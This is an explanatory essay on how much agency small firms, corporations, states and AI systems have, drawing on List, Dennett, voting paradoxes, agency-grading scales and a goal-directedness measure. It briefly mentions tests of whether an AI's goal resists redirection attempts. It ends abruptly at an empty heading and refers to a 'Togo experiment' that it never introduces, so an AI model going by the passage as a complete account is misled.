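# How Much Agency Small Firms, Large Corporations, States and AI Systems Have

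## What counts as an agent, and how a group can be one

In philosophy, an agent is something that represents how things are and acts on those representations to pursue its goals. Agency is the capacity to do this. Adult humans are the standard example, but people often describe other things as agents too. They say that a supermarket chain wants to drive out its rivals, that Washington has decided on sanctions, or that an AI system booked the wrong flight because it thought the meeting was on Tuesday. Economists and historians write similarly about firms and states, and the law lets a company own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name.

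It isn't obvious that companies, governments and AI systems literally want anything. A company has no brain, a government is a very large number of people, most of whom have never met, and an AI system is software on somebody's computers. Talk of what they want may be shorthand for something else. Or it may be true, but truer of a large corporation than of a corner shop, for example, or of a state than of an AI program with a payment card. Interest in the AI version of the question has surged recently, but the question is old. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, notes that researchers have informally equated machine intelligence with human-like problem-solving since the 1950s.

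### Three conditions

The definition above condenses three conditions from the philosopher Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. They define an "intentional" agent, where the word covers beliefs, desires and other states that are about something. Such an agent has:

- representational states, which encode how things are (its "beliefs");
- motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be (its "desires" or "goals");
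- a capacity to act on its environment on the basis of both.

In List's example, someone wants a cup of tea, believes there is tea in the kitchen, and goes there. The trip would not make sense without both the belief and the desire.

None of the conditions requires a brain. A firm might meet them with stock records as its beliefs, a sales target as its goal, and staff who place orders based on both. List holds that agency can run on at least three kinds of "hardware": biological in people and animals, electronic in robots and software, and social in organised groups. The goals needn't be sophisticated or self-chosen. Philip Pettit (2023), List's co-author on much of this work, allows an agent's purposes to be fixed or flexible.

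So the standard for being an agent is fairly low, and agents can differ enormously in what they can do. Grading those differences takes further criteria, such as autonomy and planning. But the firm with its stock records is a harder case than it looks, because people write and read those records. Perhaps only those people have beliefs and desires, and the firm has none of its own. To be a group agent, a collective has to be an agent over and above its members.

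### Telling an agent from a lectern

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argued in *True Believers* that something has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behavior by attributing beliefs to it. This test can be applied to a company, even though nobody can open one up and look for its beliefs.

Dennett describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out what it consists of and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but if the clock is filled with liquid helium, the prediction has to come from physics again. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, then what it ought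 to want, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants given those beliefs. People play against a chess computer this way when they reason that it won't take the knight because it can see that it would then lose its rook, and it doesn't want to.

Dennett holds that a thing has beliefs if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of its behaviour, and that having beliefs involves nothing more.

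Taking the intentional stance towards a person or a chess computer yields predictions that nobody can get in practice by other means. Dennett uses this point to answer the obvious objection that his account sounds far too generous because it would cover even a lectern. If we suppose that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and desires above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. But Dennett replies that the stance does not help us predict anything new here, because everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

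Whether we need the intentional stance in practice, though, depends on our own limits. Dennett credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with a sharper form of this worry. Suppose Martians arrive who are such good physicists that they can predict every human movement from particles alone. To them we would be like thermostats, and our beliefs might exist only from the viewpoint of less capable observers. Dennett replies that the Martians could still miss a real pattern. They could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker who phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, yet not see that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Anyone may adopt the stance towards anything, but whether it works is an objective matter.

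Dennett's discussion also gives a first reason to think that agency comes in degrees. A simple thermostat has perhaps half a dozen "beliefs", and they are barely about temperature, because the same device could regulate the water level in a tank if it were wired to a different sensor. Suppose it also had eyes to spot shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do unchanged, and makes it more reasonable to say that its states are about heat, and about this room.

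List treats successful prediction from the intentional stance as good evidence that something meets the three conditions but, unlike Dennett, holds that meeting them is what makes it an agent. If the stance can't predict a thing, Dennett's view implies that it isn't an agent, while List's allows that it may be an agent that observers have misread.

### From "indispensable" to "real"

List argues that certain organised collectives are, provisionally, agents. The first premise is that social scientists can't make sense of how these collectives behave without treating them as agents. The second is that if explaining a thing's behaviour requires ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional justification for believing that it really has that property. The argument responds to the natural objection that all talk of group agents is a figure of speech, and that "Microsoft intends to increase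 profits" just means that its managers or shareholders intend to.

List supports the first premise with examples from social science. Economists apply rational-actor models to firms, and a profit-maximising firm may fit the textbook model of a self-interested maximiser better than any human does. Scholars of international relations model the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War as two players in a game. The argument covers only collectives whose behaviour this kind of explanation helps account for. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment don't qualify, and neither do workers on strike, because the agents are still the individual workers even when they share an aim. A firm or state with infighting still qualifies if outsiders need to treat it as an agent to explain its overall behaviour.

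The second premise seems plausible because of physics, where we believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields because our best theories can't do without them. List argues that we should believe in group agents for the same reason. But economists who model a firm as a perfect maximiser know that no firm is one, and they keep the model because it's simple and gives usable answers. That kind of usefulness is weak evidence that anything in the firm corresponds to the beliefs and desires the model attributes to it.

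Dennett's stockbroker example can restore some of the argument's force. If a manufacturer could replace its whole purchasing department and still order steel whenever stocks ran low, its conduct has a pattern that doesn't depend on who works there. But the Martians in Dennett's example had to choose between agents and atoms, whereas the rival explanation of a firm already includes agents, namely the people in it, with their own beliefs and desires. The second premise can't show that the firm needs a further set of its own, so the argument depends on whether the first premise is true.

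"Indispensable" is also a very strong word, and List has since softened it, at least for machines. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) asked whether it is "explanatorily indispensable" to view an AI system as an agent. In the August 2025 version of the paper, List (2025) asks whether we have "good explanatory reasons" to do so. More things will pass the softer test, but it is also easier to reply that there are good reasons to describe a group's members instead.

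### A board that contradicts itself

The best-known argument that describing the members isn't enough comes from voting theory. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit calls it the discursive dilemma and presents it as the general form of a paradox that legal scholars had found in court decisions.

Lars Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, uses the example of a three-member board deciding whether to give a junior academic tenure, a permanent post. All three agree that the candidate should get tenure if and only if he or she is both a good researcher and a good teacher. They vote on each point.

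| | Good researcher? | Good teacher? | Award tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but the majority's conclusions contradict each other. By separate votes of two to one, the board holds that the candidate is a good researcher, that the candidate is a good teacher, and that the candidate should not get what anyone who is both should get. Somebody now has to write the candidate a letter, and can't put all three conclusions in it.

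The board could decide by its votes on the premises and award tenure, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. Or it could decide by its vote on the conclusion and refuse tenure. It would then have to give up one of its two findings about the candidate, and the votes don't determine which, so its reason for refusing would be unsettled.

No cleverer way of counting will escape the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, for questions linked in this way, no voting rule short of dictatorship can meet four conditions at once, which Moen sets out as follows:

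- it works for every combination of consistent individual opinions;
- it always yields a complete and consistent set of group opinions;
- it gives every member equal weight;
- it settles each question only by the members' opinions on that question, and in the same way for every question.

With *k* linked propositions, requiring a majority above (*k* − 1)/*k* guarantees consistency. Fewer than one member in *k* then dissents from each accepted proposition, so the dissenters together can't make up the whole group. At least one member therefore agrees with everything the group has accepted, and that member is consistent. But for three propositions the threshold is more than two-thirds, which on a three-member board means unanimity, and the board will often decide nothing. Giving some members extra weight would also work, but the group would then ignore what the others know. List and Pettit prefer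 to drop the last condition and let the group's answer to one question depend on its answers to others.

A group that reasons from the premises its majority accepts can reach a conclusion that none of its members believes. Moen reports an example of Pettit's in which a conclusion holds only if three requirements are met. Each of three members thinks a different requirement fails, so all three reject the conclusion. But each requirement passes by two votes to one, so the group accepts the conclusion.

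This shows that a group's view on a question needn't match what its members think about that question, and that the same people with the same opinions can reach different decisions under different rules. It doesn't show that a group mind makes the decisions. In the tenure case, an individualist can correctly say that the members' votes and the rule for combining them explain everything. But that explanation has to include the rule, which belongs to the organisation. Without such a rule, the case for a group agent is much weaker. Moen points out in *Redundant Group Agency* that a group under a dictator is not an agent in its own right, because its attitudes are the dictator's. This makes it hard to count a shop as a group agent if its owner decides everything.

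Moen's main objection goes further, holding that the rule does not control the outcome even on a board. Suppose that B and C care most about refusing tenure, and know that the votes on the premises will decide. B privately thinks the candidate's research is good enough but votes against it, and C does the same with the teaching. Both premises then fail, so tenure is refused and there is no contradiction for the rule to resolve. If B and C cared most about the premises, and the board used the conclusion-based rule, they would misreport their views on tenure instead. The outcome follows what the members want, whichever rule the board adopts.

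Tactical voting can also give a group beliefs that look irrational from outside. Moen imagines a political party whose members all accept that greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming. Two-thirds of them oppose policies to cut emissions, so they vote against the party accepting this claim to keep it from supporting such policies. The party then officially denies something that every member believes. Someone who treated the party as a rational agent that follows the evidence would not have predicted this, but the members' policy preferences explain it.

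This is a good argument against taking a committee's stated beliefs at face value, but a weaker one for rejecting group agents altogether. Moen assumes that voters know how their colleagues will vote, which is fair for three people in a room but a poor assumption for a corporation with thousands of employees and several layers of management. B also has a reason to lie about the research only because of the rule the board uses. (Moen would answer that the rule is just part of B's surroundings.) And once the party has an official line, an outsider can predict its next leaflet better by reading that line than by polling the members about climate science. Moen claims only that the intentional stance is less reliable with groups than with individuals, which is compatible with groups being agents to a lesser degree.

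### Real intentions and "as if" intentions

Other critics think no evidence about voting or prediction could show that a group has intentions, because a group is the wrong kind of thing to have them. In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argues that individual members are always causally responsible for whatever a corporation does, and that the intentions we ascribe to a corporation are only ever "as if" intentions.

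*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) sets out the argument that corporations have no intentions of their own. A person's intentions are intrinsic because they literally reside in the person's conscious mind. A corporation has no such mind, and it doesn't gain intentions when people describe it by analogy with a person or when a legal system declares that everyone is to treat it as if it had them. Velasquez had argued since 1983 that corporate acts originate in the members, against Peter French's view that a company's decision rules turn individual acts into corporate ones.

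Defenders of group agency can accept the first claim. List agrees that a group can't act unless some of its members act. But contributing to an act is different from having the intention behind it. In Pettit's example with three requirements, the group acts on a conclusion that no member accepts. If only people have real intentions, and the group's is only "as if", it's hard to say whose real intention the decision expresses. Perhaps each member intends to follow the rule, but still none of them intends this particular conclusion rather than the opposite one.

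The second claim is harder to answer because it depends on how one defines an intention. If intentions must reside in a conscious mind, Velasquez is right that companies have none, and neither does any AI system that isn't conscious. List's conditions require only states that function as beliefs and goals. On that definition, one can investigate a firm's agency by examining its records, its targets and what it did about them. Velasquez's definition doesn't help to distinguish a street stall from the United States, because the answer would be the same for both.

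### Groups and AI systems side by side

Much of this also applies to software. List calls group agents a special case of artificial intelligence, made up of people instead of computer hardware. Both must combine information from many sources into something consistent enough to act on, and revise it when circumstances change.

The parallel breaks at the relation to human beings. People make up a group agent, and it stops when they stop. People typically only design an AI system and set it going, after which it may run with little or no human input. List concludes that AI systems could become more autonomous than group agents can. The irreducibility puzzle also mostly disappears for them. It took a theorem to show that a board's opinions can come apart from its members' opinions, because the members' opinions are what the board's are built from. An AI system's states aren't built from its designers'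 opinions in the first place. (Whether today's language models have the right kind of states at all is a separate dispute, and some theorists who tie agency to living organisms say they don't.)

Agency in List's sense doesn't require consciousness, since none of the three conditions involves experience. It doesn't require moral responsibility either. To be responsible, List says, an agent must also be able to judge what is right and wrong and respond to that judgement, have the information needed to do so, and have control over the choice. A dog that scratches at the door to get out meets the three conditions for agency, but nobody thinks it is morally responsible for damaging the door. One can therefore ask how much agency a corporation or an AI system has without settling whether the corporation can be guilty or the AI system can suffer.

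## The criteria used to grade agency

A dog that scratches at the door, a corner shop that reorders from its stock records and the US government can all meet List's three conditions. A yes-or-no test puts all three in the same class, so anyone who thinks the government has more agency than the dog needs another way to show it.

*Degrees of Agency* (2022), a blog post that discusses companies and governments as well as simpler systems, starts from the same complaint. It suggests keeping the existing tests and looking at how richly an entity meets each one. An entity may respond to few or many stimuli, represent the world crudely or subtly, and be capable of simple or complex actions. Each addition to Dennett's thermostat gave it more agency in this way.

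The hard part is choosing what to grade. Several schemes exist, and they overlap without agreeing.

### From three guidelines to a profile

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders (2004) proposed three guidelines for agency. An agent is interactive (a stimulus changes its state), autonomous (it can change state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state). According to *Degrees of Agency*, even a machine made of matchboxes can meet them. The machine plays noughts and crosses. The beads in each box stand for possible moves, and they change after each game so that the machine's play improves. Somebody has to move the beads, so the machine looks autonomous only if we count that person's hands as part of it. Floridi and Sanders accept this because they think whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction",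 the set of features that an observer chooses to describe.

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replaces guidelines with five dimensions on which a system can score high or low:

- goal-directedness: it seeks certain states in many situations and restores them after a disturbance;
- autonomy: it starts its own activity and, at higher levels, relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in;
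- efficacy: its behaviour affects the world without somebody else's help;
- planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period;
- intentionality: it acts for reasons, for which Dung thinks it is enough to have beliefs and to be able to reflect on one's reasons and reject them.

Goal-directedness comes first because Dung holds that the other four criteria don't contribute to agency without it. A robot that moved at random would start moving on its own and might cause a lot of damage, but it wouldn't be an agent. Bacteria are agents to a slight degree because they reliably avoid harmful substances.

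In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) include breadth, which Dung's list omits. They compared seven definitions of AI agents from computer science and identified four properties, each graded from 0 to 5: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. At level 1 of autonomy, a system can do a single task by itself. At level 3 it does most tasks but needs its principal for critical decisions, and at level 5 it does everything without oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system is contained, limited and reliably aligned. They graded four systems as examples.

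| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The two language models are long out of date, but the grades still show how profiles can be compared. Under Dung's rule, one system has more agency overall than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By that rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has more agency than ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and the Waymo car has more than AlphaGo. The rule does not rank the other three pairs. For example, the car acts more independently than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has more effect, but it can only drive. Ranking such a pair requires a separate decision about how much each dimension matters.

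"Goal complexity" seems to combine how many parts a goal has with how far ahead an agent must look to reach it. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a higher grade than AlphaGo in this column because AlphaGo pursues the single goal of winning. But AlphaGo would probably get the higher grade for planning. It simulates possible continuations of the game before it moves, which Dung treats as proof of some ability to plan, while ChatGPT-3.5 is a poor long-range planner because it can't carry anything over from one conversation to the next.

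Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, grade agency on three dimensions and leave out efficacy and generality. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences from task to task. Independent operation is how far it proceeds by making reasonable assumptions instead of asking for clarification. Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first approach fails. Preference rigidity is compatible with adaptability if the system keeps the same ends and changes its means. For example, a shop that has aimed for twenty years to have the lowest prices in town, and has changed suppliers nine times to achieve this, would do well on both.

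### What "autonomy" means

All of these schemes include autonomy under some name, but they differ more than this suggests. For example, they might give different autonomy ratings to a software agent that receives a one-line instruction in the morning, then writes and tests code until the evening without further contact.

A coding agent that works alone all day is very autonomous by one old and common definition. *Active Inference* (2026) recounts that the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings took autonomy to mean independence of execution. The agent would also do well on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which concerns step-by-step guidance. But it doesn't reach even the minimal level of autonomy in Dung's account, because it does nothing until somebody prompts it. It also falls short of the definition in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*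 (2026), which combines freedom from outside control with generating one's own goals. The agent chooses how to do a job that somebody else has chosen, and *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes this gap as the difference between autonomy in means and autonomy in ends.

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) puts the most weight on whether a system starts acting on its own. Its "idle-gap test" is whether the system still does anything when every prompt, schedule and outside event is removed. The scale, which also runs from 0 to 5, has separate scores for working and idle periods. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 2.29 while working and 0.57 while idle. Of six systems, only a companion program called Airi passed the idle-gap test. Airi scored 3.86 for idle periods, but this is weak evidence because Presgraves built Airi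 and was the only rater.

The test is more useful than the scores, and it applies to organisations with some adjustment. No company can be observed without customers, bills or weather, but Presgraves also distinguishes a clock that determines what a system does from one that only gives it time to act, and this distinction can be applied to companies. An automatic payment on the first of the month is an example of the first kind. A monthly board meeting is an example of the second, because the calendar sets when the directors meet but not what they decide.

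Asking for help can raise an agent's score under one definition and lower it under another. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses a six-level scale by Mirsky, on which an agent at level 2 can carry out well-defined sub-tasks alone, while an agent at level 3 can also recognise that a situation is beyond it and hand control to a human. On Boddy and Joseph's account, asking for clarification tends to lower the score. A trainee who phones the manager about a strange invoice would therefore move up Mirsky's scale and down Boddy and Joseph's.

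The most practical meaning of autonomy for comparing firms, states and AI systems is how far an agent acts without outside direction or approval. Starting its own activity is evidence of autonomy, and setting its own goals is stronger evidence. Learning belongs under adaptability, which is a separate criterion.

The word "outside" is easy to apply to a piece of software but awkward to apply to a group. A small firm may be highly autonomous if its owner counts as part of it, but the same firm has almost no autonomy if the owner counts as an outsider who directs it. Similar questions arise for shareholders, voters and parent companies. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) notes that the boundary between a system and its environment is especially fuzzy when systems sit inside one another, as departments sit inside governments.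 The only remedy is to state where the boundary lies before grading and to keep it there for all the criteria.

### Six criteria and the evidence for them

Six criteria cover most of what these schemes grade, and each can apply to a firm, a state and an AI system.

Goal-directedness is the degree to which stable, consistent goals explain an entity's behaviour. It includes preference rigidity and most of goal persistence. Autonomy has the meaning given above.

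Adaptability is how well an agent changes its methods and rules when circumstances change. It needs a separate grade from autonomy because the two often differ. For example, a subsidiary that needs head office's approval for everything can still learn quickly. Miehling and colleagues divide adaptation into three steps. A shop adapts to context when it orders more umbrellas because rain is forecast. It adapts its parameters when it changes its reordering formula after running out twice. Its adaptation is reflective when it asks whether it should sell umbrellas at all. Miehling and colleagues place humans on the third step and language models on the first, because a conversation changes a model's answers but not its internal parameters.

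Efficacy is how much an agent can change in the world, given its powers and resources. Planning horizon is how far ahead it can pursue a goal through connected steps. This is part of goal complexity, but it is graded separately here. Generality is the range of tasks and settings in which an agent can act competently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel measure it against the full range of human cognitive tasks. A firm could in principle hire somebody for any of those, so its grade has to reflect what it does competently now.

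This report leaves out two criteria from the older lists, interactivity and Dung's intentionality. Interactivity is already part of being an agent. Dung's intentionality combines having beliefs, which is also part of being an agent, with the ability to reflect on one's reasons. Leaving out that ability is a real loss, because an agent that can ask whether its goal is worth pursuing differs from one that can only pursue it, and reflective adaptation captures only part of that difference. But it is hard to find evidence of the ability that means the same thing in a cabinet meeting and in a language model.

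For the six that remain, the evidence might look like this.

| | In a firm | In a state | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Decisions by different managers serve the same target, and the firm returns to it after setbacks | Separate ministries act towards a declared aim, even at some cost to themselves | It keeps to its goal when instructions are ambiguous or somebody tries to divert it |
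| Autonomy | It sets prices, hires and invests without approval from a lender or parent company | It acts without permission from allies, creditors or a stronger state | It starts and finishes work without prompts, approvals or rescue |
| Adaptability | It changes its products or procedures after losses | It rewrites laws or doctrines after a failure | It changes its approach after an error and keeps the lesson for the next task |
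| Efficacy | Its money, staff and market share, and what rivals and customers did because of it | Its revenue, territory and armed force, and what other states did because of it | Its tools, accounts and permissions, and what it changed with them |
| Planning horizon | It gives up profit now for a project that pays only after several later steps | Its programmes run for years and survive a change of government | It completes long tasks whose later steps depend on earlier ones |
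| Generality | It runs several unlike businesses competently | It handles courts, schools, taxes and defence at the same time | It reaches a set standard on many unrelated tasks |

Nearly all of these criteria concern outward behaviour. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy* objects that inferring agency only from behaviour ends up defining agency as that behaviour, and that behaviour can easily mislead us about what is happening inside a system.

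Some tests look slightly beyond behaviour to what controls it. Animal researchers distinguish goals from habits by making a reward less desirable, for instance by making a food unpleasant, and then checking whether the animal still works for it. Dung cites these experiments as a way to detect control by goals. Ordinary events sometimes provide the same test for organisations. If a company adopted an odd legal structure only to get a tax break, and keeps it for ten years after the tax break ends, keeping it looks like habit.

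The inner workings of groups are easier to examine because much of them is recorded in minutes, budgets and memos, though these records can be self-serving, as the official line on global warming of Moen's party would show. For AI systems, Boddy and Joseph propose training probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activations, to measure and adjust their three dimensions directly, but they haven't yet shown that this works. Behavioural tests for AI are further along. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes FIT-Eval, a protocol for testing whether a system's goal stays stable under ambiguity and under deliberate attempts to redirect it. Researchers have also designed tests of goal-directedness for language models, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success alone is an increasingly weak sign of which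 goals a capable model has.

Luck also makes agency hard to grade. A firm whose sales rise during a boom may have pursued growth skilfully, or it may only have stayed open. To tell which, we need to know what the firm would have chosen if growth had not been its goal.

### Measuring goal-directedness in bits

Under Dennett's test, a thing has a goal to the extent that the goal helps predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this test into a number, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is how much better the thing's behaviour can be predicted by assuming it has the goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

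The running example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with a piece of cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then goes left or right. The calculation has four steps.

1. State the goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Here, getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1.
2. Describe how a creature with that goal would behave at every level of skill, from hopeless to perfect. For each level of average success, take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the description assumes nothing except the goal and the skill. This is the "maximum entropy" part.
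3. Find the skill level that best predicts what the mouse actually does.
4. Subtract the score of a prediction that treats all options as equally likely.

For one decision among *n* options, this gives:

MEG = the maximum over *β* of the average of [log₂ *p*(choice) − log₂(1/*n*)]

Here *p*(choice) is the probability that the model assigns to the option taken. It equals exp(*β* × the utility of that option), divided by the sum of the same expression over all *n* options. The number *β* represents skill. When *β* is zero, all options are equally likely, and as *β* grows, the best option becomes more likely. For a series of decisions, one adds up the terms, and the utility of each option has to include the value of what it makes possible later.

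If a mouse goes towards the cheese nine times in ten, whichever side the cheese is on, the best-fitting model gives that choice a probability of 0.9. The model's average score is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47. Random guessing scores log₂ ½, or −1. The difference is about 0.53 bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Best-fitting *β* | MEG in bits |
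|---|---|---|
| Always | infinite | 1 |
| 9 times in 10 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| 8 times in 10 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Half the time | 0 | 0 |
| Never | minus infinite | 1 |

(MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figures are 0.69 for the perfect mouse and 0.19 for the one that succeeds eight times in ten.)

The score in the last row is correct. A mouse that avoids the cheese every time isn't doing so by accident, and the goal of reaching the cheese predicts its movements perfectly once we reverse the sign. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make such scores negative instead. A mouse that always turns right, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 for cheese because anyone could predict its next move without knowing about the cheese.

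MacDermott and colleagues consider goals about outcomes in the world and exclude goals about the actions themselves. If any goal were allowed, one could always say that a thing wants to do exactly what it does, and any fixed behaviour, such as a lectern standing still, would get the maximum score.

The scores of different entities can't be compared directly, because the maximum for one decision is log₂ *n*. This is 1 bit with two options and 4 bits with sixteen. Suppose a firm chooses among sixteen suppliers, of which one is best and the rest are equally bad. It picks the best supplier half the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the other fifteen. It scores about 1.05 bits, slightly more than the mouse that never misses, because picking the best of sixteen options that often is very unlikely by chance. Repeated success is also unlikely by chance, so a mouse that finds the cheese ten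 times out of ten scores 10 bits.

Dividing each score by its maximum gives the mouse 100 per cent and the firm 26 per cent, which reverses the order. But the maximum depends on how the choice is described. A shop's pricing decision has two options if they are "raise it" and "leave it", and two hundred if each price counts separately. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that coarse or fine descriptions affect the result. Everybody can agree on the options in a laboratory maze, but historians still argue over which options a government had.

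In experiments using a small grid world with a cliff and a gusty wind, they widened the target area from one square to four along each of two edges and scored the best possible behaviour each time. The score for reaching the target fell as the target grew, even though the behaviour remained optimal. Reaching a goal is weak evidence of aiming for it when many ways of behaving would reach it, as with the firm in the boom.

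Nobody can calculate MEG for a real corporation or state, because that requires running alternative behaviours in the same environment, and a real economy cannot be rerun. MEG is still useful as a reminder to ask, before crediting a firm with a goal, what it would have done with no goal or a different one, and how many other things it could have done.

### Intelligence and power

Agency is easily confused with capability and intelligence. Boddy and Joseph object that tests of AI agents mostly count completed tasks, which conflates how capable a system is with how much agency it has. A chatbot can be very capable and still have less agency because it does nothing until someone types. The bacteria in Dung's example pursue a few goals with almost no intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, the Moritz College of Law's announcement of a lecture by Floridi, says that AI has achieved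 "a decoupling of successful agency from intelligence".

That last claim is too strong for the criteria used here. Dung expects long-range planning to correlate strongly with general intelligence, and an entity probably couldn't be competent at many unrelated tasks without general intelligence. So planning horizon and generality partly measure intelligence, while goal-directedness and autonomy need not. Similarly, Presgraves notes that a "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system can complete, reflects what the system can do once told to act, but doesn't show whether it acts without being told to. A time horizon also counts hours of skilled human work rather than calendar time, so a system might finish a week's worth of programming in an afternoon without having any plans beyond that day.

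Power is the ability to bring about effects, and something without goals, such as a hurricane, can have a lot of it. *Degrees of Agency* divides the power of organisations into moving matter, money and minds. A bulk shipping company moves a great deal of matter and few minds, Alphabet and Meta earn their money by moving minds, and Amazon does all three. The post also observes that Germany is evidently more powerful than Liechtenstein. That may not give Germany more agency, because Liechtenstein may be just as consistent in its aims and plan just as far ahead. If Liechtenstein does have less agency, most of the difference has to come from efficacy, the criterion that least clearly belongs on the list.

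### The paralysed planner

A person who is completely paralysed but awake can still have firm goals, a good understanding of the situation and a detailed plan. Dung considers a slightly milder case, people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes. On Dung's account, they are agents, but their lack of efficacy diminishes their agency even though they score highly on every other dimension. People with paraplegia aren't affected, since they have many ways of acting directly on the world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are stricter, and hold that an entity unable to interact with and influence its environment isn't an agent at all.

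One reason to count efficacy is that agency is the capacity to act, and a plan that can't affect anything isn't an action. List's third condition requires a capacity to act on the environment, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG always gives a system a score of zero for a goal that its decisions can't affect. Efficacy also matters to anyone worried about harm, because an AI system that recommends trades and one that executes them may reason identically, but only the second can lose money by itself.

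The argument against using efficacy is that it seems to depend more on the circumstances than on the agent. If the paralysed planner is given a working switch and a computer, the planner's efficacy rises enormously, but their goals, knowledge and judgement don't change. The same happens when somebody connects a language model to a payment card. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves say that one underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings. If agency is something an entity has in itself, efficacy is a poor measure of it, and Boddy and Joseph's scheme leaves efficacy out.

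Both sides have a point, because "capacity to act" can mean the ability to choose and direct actions or the means to carry them out. On List's definition, an agent needs some minimum of these means, but having more doesn't necessarily make it more of an agent. A government that doubles its army can do more, but it may be no better at knowing what it wants or sticking to it.

Efficacy is also hard to grade in groups. Dung defines it as affecting the world without anyone else's mediation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade it by how much control an agent has and the kind of environment it acts in: simulated, "mediated" (where humans must carry out its wishes) or physical. Minor control over a physical environment and intermediate control over a mediated one both score 3. If we applied this scale to groups unchanged, a central bank that steers an economy through other people's decisions might score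 the same as a robot lawnmower. This hardly refutes the scale, since they designed it for AI agents and offer it only as a rough guide. But a state acts only through its officials, and if officials count as mediators, no state can act directly on anything.

It makes more sense to treat a group's staff as part of the group, as a person's hands are part of the person, and to grade efficacy by what the group's powers and resources let it change. Efficacy then needs its own column in the agency profile so that it doesn't inflate the other grades. Readers who think the paralysed planner is as much an agent as the rest of us can ignore that column and compare the other five.

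## Owner-run small firms: an experiment in Togo

Before grading a small firm on these criteria, we have to decide whether it is anything more than its owner. Suppose a hairdresser has one assistant but decides alone what to charge, when to open and whether to buy a second dryer. By Moen's reasoning about dictators, the salon isn't a group agent, and saying that it wants more customers just means that the hairdresser does.

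If so, the salon's goals are whatever its owner wants from it, which may include getting home before the children do. It can change direction as fast as the owner can, because nobody else has to agree. It will probably close when the owner stops running it, unless somebody buys or inherits it, and then its goals become the new owner's.

### Firms whose founders died

A founder's death can show how much a firm depends on one person. *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, by Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide, found that a founder's death mainly reduced small start-ups' chances of survival and larger ones' growth. The larger start-ups' sales were about 60 per cent lower on average. According to a University of Warwick summary of an earlier version, survival two years after the death was 20 per cent lower than at similar firms whose founders were still alive.

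The damage was greater when the manager who died was the founder than when it was somebody else. This suggests that a botched handover, which could hurt any firm that suddenly loses its manager, may not be the whole explanation. In Monash University's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, Becker attributes the loss to the founder's "specialness".

These results show that young firms depend heavily on their founders, but not that a firm and its founder are one agent. A football team may collapse without its best striker even though it has other players. Some of the start-ups carried on for years without their founders, so something else must have kept them going, perhaps staff who knew the work or customers who kept coming.

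None of the businesses in the Togo experiment was a registered company, and the median business had two workers. Seven years later, a quarter of the owners were running more than one business. If an owner takes money out of a fabric stall to stock a food stall that sells better, the owner's plans explain why the fabric stall shrank, and it would be odd to say the stall had plans too. For firms like these, it makes sense to grade the agency of the owner and the business together.

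### Two kinds of training

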